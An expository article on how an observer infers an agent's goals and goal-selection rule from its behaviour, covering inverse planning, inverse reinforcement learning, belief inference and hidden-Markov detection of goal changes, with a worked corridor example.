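# Inferring how an agent chooses and pursues its goals from its behaviour

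## The observer's problem: one rule, changing goals

An observer who watches someone act can try to infer the goal behind their actions and, from a series of goals, the rule the person uses to choose them. Psychologists study how people do this. Computer scientists build the ability into tutoring systems, self-driving cars, poker bots and other software that must deal with people or programs. The task is much harder when the agent chooses new goals along the way than when it pursues one goal throughout.

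*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman on a street who stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically towards a destination that never changed. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand that the observer didn't know about, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next destination. One could add that she may have planned badly, taken a wrong turning and only now noticed.

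Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If the woman moves erratically, she will probably turn round again, because her destination still lies behind her. If she changed her mind, she probably won't. If she was running an errand, she won't come back either, but there should be something where she turned, such as a letterbox or a shop door, and her next turn should be at another such place. So to predict where she will go, an observer needs some idea of how she decides as well as her current direction.

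### Goals and the rule that picks them

In this field, an agent is anything whose behaviour an observer explains by what it is trying to achieve, such as a person, a mouse, a robot or a chess program. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a narrower definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which agents are systems whose outputs are moved by reasons. This excludes things that reach a good outcome by accident. A ball rolling down a passage towards a shop would keep rolling the same way if the shop moved, but a person walking to the shop would turn round. The observer is the person or machine making the inference, and in the simplest case only watches the agent.

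"Goal" has no agreed technical meaning. *What's the Goal?*, a review of the role of goals in mental illness, collects definitions that range from a desired state to a reward function, a task set and a stretch of policy that the agent follows for some time. The simplest definition, which is enough for most purposes, is that a goal is a state or outcome the agent is currently trying to bring about. Baker and colleagues start from the same idea. The word "currently" matters because the agent may want something else a minute later.

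An observer can then distinguish two kinds of choice. Goal selection is choosing which goal to pursue and when to drop it for another, while goal pursuit is choosing actions that lead to the current goal. Psychologists have long drawn a similar line between goal-setting and goal-striving. *GOALIATH* recalls that Heckhausen and Gollwitzer compared the moment between them, when wishing becomes intending, to Caesar crossing the Rubicon. *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex* (2021) argues, however, that picking a goal is itself an action, though a more abstract one, so selection and pursuit differ in level but not in kind. An observer can accept that and still separate the two, because every action gives evidence of pursuit, while evidence of selection comes mainly when the agent changes goals.

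The agent's decision model is the rule, together with its parameters, that turns the agent's situation into a choice of goals and actions. The selection rule is the part of this model that governs the choice of goals. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes the general pattern. A "planner" takes a problem setting and a set of parameters and produces behaviour. The parameters may include what the agent values, how much it cares about the future, and any mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. An "inverse planner" infers the parameters from the behaviour.

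### What "fixed" means

A decision model is fixed if its rule and parameters stay constant while the observer watches, however many times the current goal changes.

*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes a software agent that keeps its goals in a stack and always selects the top one. A new goal goes on top unless an identical one is already in the stack. The agent selects a goal only when it has finished its current one or when a new one has just arrived. If it switches to the new goal, the old one keeps its place in the stack and the agent returns to it later. An agent like this could switch goals ten times in an hour without any change in how it chooses them.

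Other writers draw the line between fixed and changing elsewhere. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field, sort methods by whether they assume fixed or changing behaviour. They warn that the meaning of "change" varies from author to author. The basic notion is that the agent can adapt its decision making to what it has observed. Their example of a fixed agent is a simple "Markovian" one, which chooses its action from the latest observation alone, whatever happened before:

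P(a | H) = P(a | oₜ)

Here, a is an action, H is the whole history of observations, and oₜ is the most recent observation. The paper's example of a changing agent is one that learns models of the agents around it and acts on what it has learned.

The agent with the stack fits neither example well. It may act differently in the same place at different times, because its action depends on which goals are on its stack. If the observations cover only the outside world, the agent fails the Markovian test even though it has learned nothing and its rule hasn't changed.

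*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) represents an agent by a "type", a black box that takes in the entire history and returns a probability for each action. Since the history contains everything the agent could have learned from, a single unchanging type can describe an agent that learns. The paper also allows the type to change, by letting it be drawn at random again at every step. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had done this in experiments with human players, so that a person could move between several simple types instead of following one complex type that contained them all.

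The same behaviour can therefore be explained by one complicated fixed rule or by a succession of simple ones. If the observer allows any function of the history to count as a rule, then every agent has a fixed decision model, and assuming that an agent has one excludes no behaviour. The assumption is informative only if the observer commits to a family of rules narrow enough for some behaviour to fall outside it, for example "finish the current goal, then take the nearest one left".

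Observers assume that an agent's way of choosing stays fixed so that early observations count as evidence about later ones. Without this assumption, they face what *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls policy drift: when all agents keep updating, the record of their interaction does not come from any one stable pattern of play. A weaker assumption is that the agent switches between a few stable strategies and keeps each for a while. The agent must keep each for a while because, as *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) notes, an opponent that switched too often would look random. Albrecht and Stone listed modelling changing behaviour as an open problem in the field, because so little constrains what another agent may do in future. How safe it is to assume a fixed way of choosing depends partly on how long the observer watches, since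 a person may choose in the same way for an afternoon but not for a decade.

### A corridor as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting for these questions is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. In a small example, a corridor has positions numbered 0 to 10, with a café at 0 and a library at 10. An agent starts at position 5 and receives a reward of −1 for every step.

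Each *state* of an MDP describes everything about the present that affects what happens next. In the corridor, the state is just the agent's position, so there are eleven states. The *actions* are what the agent can do. In the corridor, it can step left or right.

The *transition probabilities*, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Here steps always succeed, so a step right from 5 leads to 6 with probability 1. On a slippery floor, it might lead to 6 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the agent at 5. A step into the wall at either end leaves the agent where it is. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that steps right from 5 reaches 6 whether it came from the café or the library.

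*Rewards* are numbers assigned to each step. An agent whose goal is the library receives −1 for every step until it reaches position 10, and nothing after that. Baker and colleagues use the same arrangement in their mazes, where the reward is −√2 for a diagonal move and −1 for standing still, so an agent does best by taking the shortest route. An agent going to the café in the same corridor has the same states, actions and transitions, but its negative rewards stop when it reaches the café.

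The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward n steps ahead has weight γⁿ. Five steps to the library would add up to about −4.10 with γ = 0.9 and −5 with γ = 1. The corridor uses γ = 1, so totals are plain step counts. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also uses this undiscounted convention for its definitions of value.

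A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always step right" and "toss a coin" are both policies. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a policy stationary if it does not change over time.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows that policy. It obeys a recursive formula, the Bellman equation:

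V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a position is the reward for the next step plus the value of the position it leads to, averaged over the actions the agent might take and the positions where it might land. For an agent that wants the library, position 5 has value −5 under "always step right". Under "toss a coin" it has value −80, because the agent then needs 80 steps on average to reach the library.

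Under the best policy, position s has value −(10 − s) for a library-goer and −s for a café-goer. The action value, Q, is the value of taking a particular action and then acting as well as possible. For the library-goer at 5, a step right is worth −1 − 4 = −5 and a step left −1 − 6 = −7. The difference is 2 because a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the trip, the step itself and the one that undoes it. For the café-goer at 5, a step left is worth −5 and a step right −7. Inverse planning uses such differences, with Bayes' rule, to turn observed steps into probabilities of goals.

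### Two levels of choice

An ordinary MDP has a predefined reward function. This suits laboratory experiments, where the researcher normally sets the rewards, available actions and time horizon, as *What's the Goal?* observes. In everyday life, people often choose or infer these themselves, so the model needs a second level to describe their behaviour.

The upper level maps the agent's situation to a goal, and the lower level maps the goal and the situation to an action. The action changes the situation, and the cycle repeats. The situation at the upper level usually includes the time of day, how hungry the agent is and its previous goal, as well as its position. The selection rule is a probability σ(gₜ | zₜ, gₜ₋₁), where g is the goal and z is this wider situation. Goal pursuit is a policy π(aₜ | sₜ, gₜ) that takes the goal as an extra input. A decision model is fixed if σ and π both stay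 the same.

Baker and colleagues sketch something close to this in their diagram of how people understand one another, where general preferences hold across situations and new specific goals arise in each one. They did not build a working model of the preferences, and the models they tested start from the goals.

The agent with the stack sets out along the corridor for the library. At position 7 it receives a message from a friend in the café and adds "go to the café" to the top of its stack. It turns round, walks to position 0, finishes that goal and resumes the old one. It reaches the library after 19 steps.

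| Steps taken so far | Position | Next move | Current goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | right | library |
| 1 | 6 | right | library |
| 2 | 7 | left | café |
| 4 | 5 | left | café |
| 9 | 0 | right | library |
| 14 | 5 | right | library |

The agent passes through position 5 three times, going right, then left, then right. A policy that depends only on position must be partly random at 5 to fit this. If the state also includes the current goal, a single deterministic policy fits all 19 steps.

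The observer sees the layout of the corridor, the positions and the moves, but not the last column, and usually has to assume the cost of a step. The current goal is hidden, and so are the moments at which the agent selected it, the selection rule, and parameters such as how prone the agent is to missteps. The inputs to the rule may be hidden too. An observer who does not know about the message has no reason to expect a turn at position 7 and may well attribute it to noise. Albrecht and Stone note more generally that many methods assume the relevant factors in an agent's decisions are known, and that predictions can become very unreliable when these factors are neither known nor recoverable from the history.

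The agent's beliefs are hidden too. The agent might wrongly think the library is closed. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent sees its whole environment, so its beliefs match the facts. Experimenters can also reveal part of the hidden column. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) had people collect three suits of tokens and switch between them freely. Each card belonged to one suit, so a choice of card was already strong evidence of the goal. Participants also reported from time to time which suit they were after, whereas an observer on the street usually can't ask the woman about her goal.

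There are two broad strategies for studying agents of this kind. One is to infer a decision model from behaviour by proposing a family of rules, working out what each would lead the agent to do, and keeping those that fit. As Jarrett and colleagues stress, the observer must assume something about how the agent plans to draw any useful conclusion from its behaviour. The other strategy is to build agents, put them in a simulated environment and watch what patterns emerge as conditions vary. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, favour simulation because they doubt that goal-directedness is an objective quantity that an observer could infer. On their view, a measurement of goal-directedness expresses how well a formal model fits a system, and the better question is how goal-directed behaviour arises. Someone who programs a simulated agent already knows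 its rule and runs it to see the path it takes, whereas the observer in the corridor sees only the path and must infer the rule.

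## Inferring one constant goal by inverse planning

In the simplest version of the observer's problem, the agent picks one goal before it sets off and keeps it until it arrives. The observer knows the environment and has a list of possible goals. Inverse planning works out how an agent would behave under each goal, then compares that behaviour with what the agent did. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe chose the name in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* by analogy with vision, which researchers often describe as inverse graphics because the brain works back from an image to the scene behind it.

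### From a list of goals to probabilities

The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability P(g) for each. The prior represents what the observer knew before the agent moved, for example that most people in the building go to the café at noon. A goal missing from the list has probability zero whatever the agent does.

The observer then solves one MDP per goal, changing only the rewards. Each solution supplies action values:

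Q_g(s, a) = R_g(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V_g(s′)

Here V_g is the value of a state under the best policy for goal g.

If agents always took the best action, a single step left would rule out the library. Real agents misstep, so the observer assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

With β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Only differences between action values matter, because a constant added to all of them cancels. For the library-goer at position 5 of the corridor, a step right has value −5 and a step left has value −7, so with β = 1 it steps right with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷), or 0.881.

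The next step is to multiply the probabilities of the observed actions:

P(path | g) = Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

This treats each misstep as independent of the others, given the goal and the position. If the environment is random, the product also contains the transition probabilities, but these are the same for every goal and cancel later. An observer who sees only positions has to sum over the actions that could have produced each move.

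Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into probabilities of goals:

P(g | path) = P(path | g) P(g) / Σ_g′ P(path | g′) P(g′)

To predict the next action, the observer averages the predictions for each goal, weighted by how probable the goal now is:

P(next action = a | path) = Σ_g P(a | s, g) P(g | path)

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, label this constant-goal model M1(β). It has one free parameter.

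### The calculation in the corridor

Suppose the café and the library have equal priors and β = 1. A step away from the goal costs 2 more than a step towards it, so each step right multiplies the odds for the library by e², about 7.39, and each step left divides them by the same number.

| Steps seen | Odds for the library | Probability of the library | Probability that the next step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
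| none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| right | 7.39 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| right, right | 54.6 | 0.982 | 0.867 |
| right, right, left | 7.39 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| right, right, left, left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The prediction in the last column cannot exceed 0.881, because even an agent known to want the library missteps 12% of the time. Until the agent reaches one end, the probabilities depend only on how far it is from where it started, not on the order of its steps.

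The last row also shows a weakness of the constant-goal model. Most people who saw two steps right and two steps left would suspect a change of mind. The model has to treat two of the four steps as mistakes whichever goal is the true one, so the path has a probability of only 0.011 under either goal. Choosing each step by a fair coin toss would produce the same path with probability 0.0625. The posterior probability of 0.5 doesn't reveal this poor fit, because Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another.

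The result also depends on β. After one step right, the library has probability 0.622 if β = 0.25 and 0.982 if β = 2. An observer who thinks the agent is careless needs more steps to reach the same confidence. The corridor figures also assume that the agent plans as if it will make no further mistakes. In the 2007 model of Baker and colleagues, the agent's action values allow for its future mistakes. In the middle of the corridor, the value of a step away from the goal is then about 2.4 lower than that of a step towards it, and one step right gives the library a probability of 0.917.

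The observer infers a goal rather than a habit of stepping right, so the inference still applies when the surroundings change. If the café and the library swap ends after the agent's first step, and the agent knows it, the same average predicts a step left with probability 0.79.

To test whether people make such predictions, Baker and colleagues showed sixteen people an animated mouse that ran to a piece of cheese from four different starting places. In one condition, all the paths were more or less direct. In the other, the mouse always ran first to the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. The first path was identical in both conditions and passed through the spot. After seeing it, people expected the mouse to take the direct route from a new starting place. In the detour condition, they became more confident with each further path that the mouse would go through the spot again.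 The model represents "the cheese, by way of this spot" as a single constant goal. It gives this goal a low prior, because there are many possible spots and people rarely care about them, but four consistent paths can outweigh that prior.

### Estimating a whole reward function

Inverse planning from a list infers which goal on the list an agent has, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the agent's reward function. In the corridor, an observer using inverse planning chooses between two goals, but one using IRL might have to estimate eleven rewards, one for each position. Many sets of rewards would fit a walk to the library, including zero everywhere, which makes all paths equally good.

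IRL algorithms usually reduce the number of unknowns by describing each state with a few features and estimating a weight for each feature. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) did this with GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The MDP's states were more than 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, calculates how often on average drivers with those weights would encounter each feature, and compares these averages with those from the real trips. If the real drivers used motorways more than predicted, it raises the weight on motorways. It repeats this until the averages match.

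The destinations were known during this training. The researchers assumed that drivers have the same preferences among roads wherever they are going, so they could pool the trips and use IRL to estimate one set of weights for the road costs. They then used inverse planning with these costs to infer where a driver was heading from the first part of a trip, applying Bayes' rule with a prior on five destinations.

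Inverse planning and IRL differ in more than size. Baker and colleagues point out that the goals people attribute to each other have more structure than a typical IRL reward function, because they concern objects or other agents and may include subgoals or preferred routes. Inverse planning can also infer things other than rewards. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) cites recent work that infers biases in an agent's attention. Bayesian IRL produces probabilities for all possible reward functions, as inverse planning does for goals, but Gleave and Toyer (2022) report in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had shown it working only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs.

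### The maximum-entropy likelihood and its normalising term

Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole paths instead of multiplying those of single actions. For an agent with goal g, their likelihood has the form

P(path | g) = exp(β × total reward of the path) / Z_g

where Z_g is the sum of the same exponential over every path from the start to g. "Maximum entropy" refers to how they arrived at this. Many distributions over paths match the observed feature averages, and they chose the most spread-out one, which adds no preference that the data do not require.

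Paths with equal rewards therefore have equal probabilities, which is not true of the action-by-action model. If three equally good routes connect two towns and two of the routes share their first road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A Boltzmann-rational driver who chooses at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. These probabilities change on the return trip because the junctions come in a different order. In the taxi data, the maximum-entropy model's best guess shared 78.8% of its distance with the real route, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model, a small but statistically significant gain.

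Z_g matters because some goals are easier to reach than others. Suppose an agent starts at position 8 and steps left to 7. The shortest complete trip that begins this way takes 4 steps to the library and 8 to the café. If an observer left out Z_g and compared e⁻⁴ with e⁻⁸, the library would lead by a factor of about 55 only because it is nearer, even though the agent has just stepped away from it. The observer can approximate each Z_g by its largest term, which comes from the shortest path from position 8 and is e⁻² for the library and e⁻⁸ for the café. Dividing by these gives e⁻² for the library and 1 for the café, so the café leads by a factor of 7.39. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, explain the term similarly, saying that a path is evidence for a goal if it collects more reward for that goal than paths in general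 do.

If Z_g includes every detour, one step right from position 5 gives the library a probability of about 0.84 instead of 0.881. If β is below about 0.68, the sum is infinite, because the number of long detours grows faster than their weights shrink. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can happen even when every step has a negative reward.

The path formula also needs care when actions have random results. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can reach a reward of 1 by a sure path, or take a shortcut that leads either to the same reward or to a loss of 100, with equal chances. The simple formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a small price, so it may predict that an impatient agent takes the shortcut. Maximum *causal* entropy avoids this by making each action depend only on what has happened so far. It works backwards from the end of the problem with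 two equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The equations for Q and V are like the ordinary equations for the best policy, but with a "soft" maximum in place of the hard one. If the environment is deterministic, V at the starting state equals log Z_g, so the observer can compute the normalising term without listing paths. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the maximum-entropy principle to choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour.

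### Agents with incomplete information

The models so far assume that the agent knows everything about its environment. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent instead receives observations that reveal only part of the state. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible states (its belief), updates this belief as it observes more, and chooses its actions based on it. The observer then has to infer the agent's beliefs and desires together, since either can explain the same action.

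Suppose the library is open and the agent in the corridor is equally likely to prefer the library or the café. If it prefers the library, there is a 10% chance that it wrongly believes the library is closed, in which case it heads for the café. The agent steps left. If it were certain to know that the library was open, the probability that it prefers the café would now be 0.881. Allowing for the possible false belief lowers this to 0.82. The step also raises the chance that the agent thinks the library is closed, if it does prefer the library, from 10% to 45%.

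Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a full model of this kind, in which the observer also infers what the agent has seen. For a single action, their formula is

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

where B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after it looks around (B stands for the pair), D is its desires, P inside the brackets is what it perceives, S is the situation and A is the action. Read from right to left, the terms are the prior, what someone in that situation would see, how they would update their beliefs, and what they would then do. The last of these is the Boltzmann rule again. Desires stay constant throughout an episode, while beliefs may change.

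In their first experiment, a student leaves an office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots, so one truck is always missing, and one spot is hidden behind a building. In one scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that the student most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it behind the building. A method that looks only for the nearest target of the movement could not infer this goal, because the Mexican truck isn't there.

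Sixteen participants rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had first believed about the hidden spot. The analysis covered 73 scenarios with different layouts, starting points, trucks and paths. In the second experiment, 176 people saw 19 paths but not the food carts. They knew how the agent ranked three carts and that its two favourites might be closed, and they judged where each cart stood.

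The researchers compared their model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes the agent knows where everything is. NoCost assumes walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from features of the movement, with weights fitted to people's answers. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgement on scenarios not used for fitting.

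| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model is the only one that does well in every column. The belief ratings alone don't separate it from MotionHeuristic, which matches them about as well, though its predictions mostly fall into two clusters. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck", and within a type the full model's predictions of desire had almost no relation to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). Its high overall correlation for desires therefore reflects the large differences between types. All these correlations measure agreement with human observers. They are good evidence that people reason somewhat like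 the model, but they can't show whether it infers an agent's beliefs and desires correctly, because the agents were animations that had none.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, have since used the same kind of joint inference to predict when watching someone is worth the time. In a treasure hunt, players could explore or accept a small penalty to watch a better-informed player. The number of steps the model spent watching correlated at 0.83 with the number people spent.

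### What it costs, and learning to do without a planner

Inverse planning requires solving a planning problem for each candidate goal. This is trivial for eleven positions and two goals. It is much harder when the agent has incomplete information, because the agent then plans over beliefs as well as positions, and exact POMDP planning is intractable in general. For the second food-cart experiment, Baker and colleagues had to compute a plan for each of 24 possible worlds and every initial belief the agent might hold. They used approximate solvers, and they note that modern ones can handle problems with millions of states.

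Computer scientists face a similar problem in goal recognition, the same task in a more practical setting. A standard approach solves two planning problems per goal to see whether the observed actions fit a good plan for it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) turns the costs of two such plans into a probability with a Boltzmann function. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is no easier than planning, which is PSPACE-complete, meaning it has no known efficient general solution. It tests language models as an alternative because they can answer in one pass over a description of the problem.

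Another option is to learn how agents behave on the way to each goal, before the observer needs to recognise one. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, train one policy π_g per goal on recorded examples, then score a new path by how closely each policy reproduces its actions:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σₜ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

The method selects the goal with the highest score. This takes no planning at recognition time, and the policies can learn habits that a planner would miss. Elhadad and colleagues give the example of someone who could reach a shop by two equally short routes but always goes north first, through a park. If this person sets off east, a planner rates the shop and the workplace as equally likely, while a policy trained on earlier walks gives the workplace a higher score.

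They built a version of this in a small grid with two goals. After 20–40% of the path, all variants of GRAIL recognised the goal perfectly, while a method based on optimal policies had an F₁ score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.3 to 0.5. But they had written the habit into the training examples and tested on agents with the same habit, which is the most favourable case for GRAIL. When agents took optimal paths and the observer saw only the first 10%, the older method scored higher with two goals, at 0.80 against 0.73 for the simplest form of GRAIL. That form took about 5 seconds per goal to train, compared with 300 for the older method. The scores it gives each goal aren't probabilities, so they don't measure how sure the observer should be.

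Wantlin and colleagues learn the probabilities directly. Their agent sets itself goals in a simulator, practises reaching them, and labels each path with the goal it was pursuing. These labelled paths are used to train a network to predict the goal from the path. If the agent has learned to reach the goals well, the network's predictions approach the true posterior, including the effect of Z_g, without anyone having to calculate Z_g. The method requires a simulator.

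Anschel and Keren (2026) argue in *WoRD* that directly trained classifiers tend to become too sure too early, because training rewards them for putting all the probability on one goal even when the path so far fits several. Their system uses a diffusion model, a network that generates examples by removing noise step by step, to learn what paths to a given goal look like. It then applies Bayes' rule as before. In tests on recorded pedestrians and vehicles and on simulated robots, it spread probability over several goals while a path was ambiguous. The observer can also change the list of goals without retraining the model.

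A learned model has an advantage mainly where the planner's assumptions about the agent are wrong. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who take nearly the shortest path to one of 24 places. They used Bayesian inverse planning with a Boltzmann likelihood as an approximate upper bound on what their neural networks could achieve, because its assumptions matched the simulator. Planning is also easier to adapt when the environment changes. If the library moves to the other end of the corridor, a planner needs only the new map, but a policy that has learned to step right for the library needs new examples.

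## Detecting that an agent has changed its goal

In the corridor, an observer who assumes one constant goal has to treat two of the steps in "right, right, left, left" as mistakes. If the goal can change, the agent may instead have set out for the library and then decided on the café. The simplest way to allow this is to add one number to the model, the switching probability, which is the chance that the agent's goal changes between one step and the next. The observer then has to keep inferring the agent's current goal, and older steps are weaker evidence about it than recent ones.

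### Predicting and updating

The agent now has a goal for each step, g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, and each goal depends only on the one before it. The observer sees the actions but not the goals. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model.

Before each new step, the observer predicts the goal from what they believed after the last one:

P(gₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) = Σ_gₜ₋₁ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁) P(gₜ₋₁ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

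After seeing the step, the observer updates the prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(gₜ | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(aₜ | sₜ, gₜ) P(gₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Repeating the prediction and update steps is known as filtering. The update is the same as in the constant-goal model, including the Boltzmann likelihood. The prediction step, which that model lacks, moves a little probability from each goal to the others, so the observer never becomes completely sure of any goal. If the switching probability is zero, the prediction changes nothing and the model reduces to the constant-goal one.

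The observer doesn't have to solve any new planning problems, because the agent plans each step as though it will keep its current goal. The model of how the agent decides also stays fixed, because the chance of a goal change is constant.

Researchers define a goal change in two slightly different ways. In the 2009 maze models, which Baker's *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012) describes formally, the agent sometimes draws a goal from a fixed distribution over all the goals, including its current one. With K equally likely goals, the probability of switching to a different goal is (K − 1)/K times the probability of a draw. With two goals, a 0.2 chance of a draw therefore gives a 0.1 chance of a switch. Baker and colleagues (2007) instead defined a change as always leading to a different goal, and the corridor example uses this definition.

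### The same four steps with a changeable goal

Suppose that before every step after the first, the agent's goal switches between the library and the café with probability 0.1. Everything else is as before, with equal priors and β = 1.

| Steps seen | Library, constant goal | Library, changeable goal | Next step right, constant goal | Next step right, changeable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
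| right | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.732 |
| right, right | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.867 | 0.785 |
| right, right, left | 0.881 | 0.485 | 0.790 | 0.491 |
| right, right, left, left | 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.5 | 0.265 |

After two steps right, the library has probability 0.968. Before accounting for the next step, the observer allows for a flip, which lowers this to 0.9 × 0.968 + 0.1 × 0.032, or 0.875. The odds for the library are then about 7 to 1. A step left divides them by 7.39, which lowers the library's probability to 0.485 and makes the two goals almost equally likely.

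One step left has this effect however long the agent has been walking right. Steps right can never raise the library's probability above 0.983, and allowing for the chance that the goal has flipped lowers it to at most 0.886 before the next step. After two or more steps right, a single step left therefore reduces the library's probability to about 0.5. In the constant-goal model, an agent that has taken four steps right must take four steps left before the goals are equally likely again.

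The observer can't tell from one step left whether the agent has changed its goal or made a misstep, because the two are about equally likely (10% and 12%). The next step mostly resolves the ambiguity. A second step left lowers the probability that the goal is the library to 0.114, while a step right would have raised it to 0.876.

If the goal can change, the order of the steps also matters. "Right, left, right, left" and "right, right, left, left" end in the same place, and the constant-goal model gives the library a probability of 0.5 after either path. The changeable-goal model gives it 0.298 after the first and 0.114 after the second, because two steps left in a row are stronger evidence of a change than two separate ones.

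The switching model also fits the path better. It gives "right, right, left, left" a probability of 0.040, compared with 0.011 for the constant-goal model. Tossing a coin for each step gives a higher probability than either, 0.0625, because four steps are too few to show much of a pattern. For three steps right and then three left, the switching model gives the highest probability, 0.021, compared with 0.016 for the coin and 0.0012 for the constant-goal model.

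These results depend on the switching probability. If it is 0.01, the library still has probability 0.371 after the four steps. If it is 0.5, both goals are equally likely before each step, so only the latest step affects the result and the library has probability 0.119. The observer can choose the switching probability from general knowledge or estimate it from many paths.

### Looking back at an earlier goal

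Filtering estimates what the agent wants now. An observer may also want to know what the agent wanted at an earlier step, and can use its later steps as evidence too. For example, a single step left may be hard to interpret, but if the agent then keeps going left, the first step was probably deliberate.

To use this evidence, the observer works backwards from the end of the path. Let B(gₜ) be the probability of all the actions after step t, given the goal at step t. It equals 1 at the last step, and at earlier steps

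B(gₜ) = Σ_gₜ₊₁ P(gₜ₊₁ | gₜ) P(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁) B(gₜ₊₁)

The observer multiplies this by the result of filtering:

P(gₜ | whole path) ∝ P(gₜ | a₁, …, aₜ) B(gₜ)

This is known as smoothing, and the whole procedure as the forward-backward algorithm.

| Step | Move | Library, judged at the time | Library, judged after all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| 2 | right | 0.968 | 0.814 |
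| 3 | left | 0.485 | 0.186 |
| 4 | left | 0.114 | 0.114 |

The largest revision is at the third step. The library's probability also falls somewhat at the second step, because the agent might have already changed its goal and taken that step by mistake. In the constant-goal model, the library's probability in retrospect is 0.5 at all four steps, because the goal must be the same throughout.

The observer can also compare whole sequences of goals. A path of four steps has sixteen possible sequences, and the most probable is "library, library, café, café", with probability 0.61. The probability that the goal never changed is 0.20, so the observer should favour a change of goal but can't yet rule out that the agent kept the same goal and made two missteps.

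The number of sequences doubles with every step, and a path of 40 steps has over a trillion. The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing them because each pass needs only the results for the neighbouring step, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the path. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that finding the most probable sequence is also tractable. They also show that inferring the best combination of goals is NP-hard if the agent pursues many goals at once and each action may depend on all of them. This means that no known method solves every case efficiently, although the problem stays manageable if the number of simultaneous goals is small.

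### Testing the models against people's judgements

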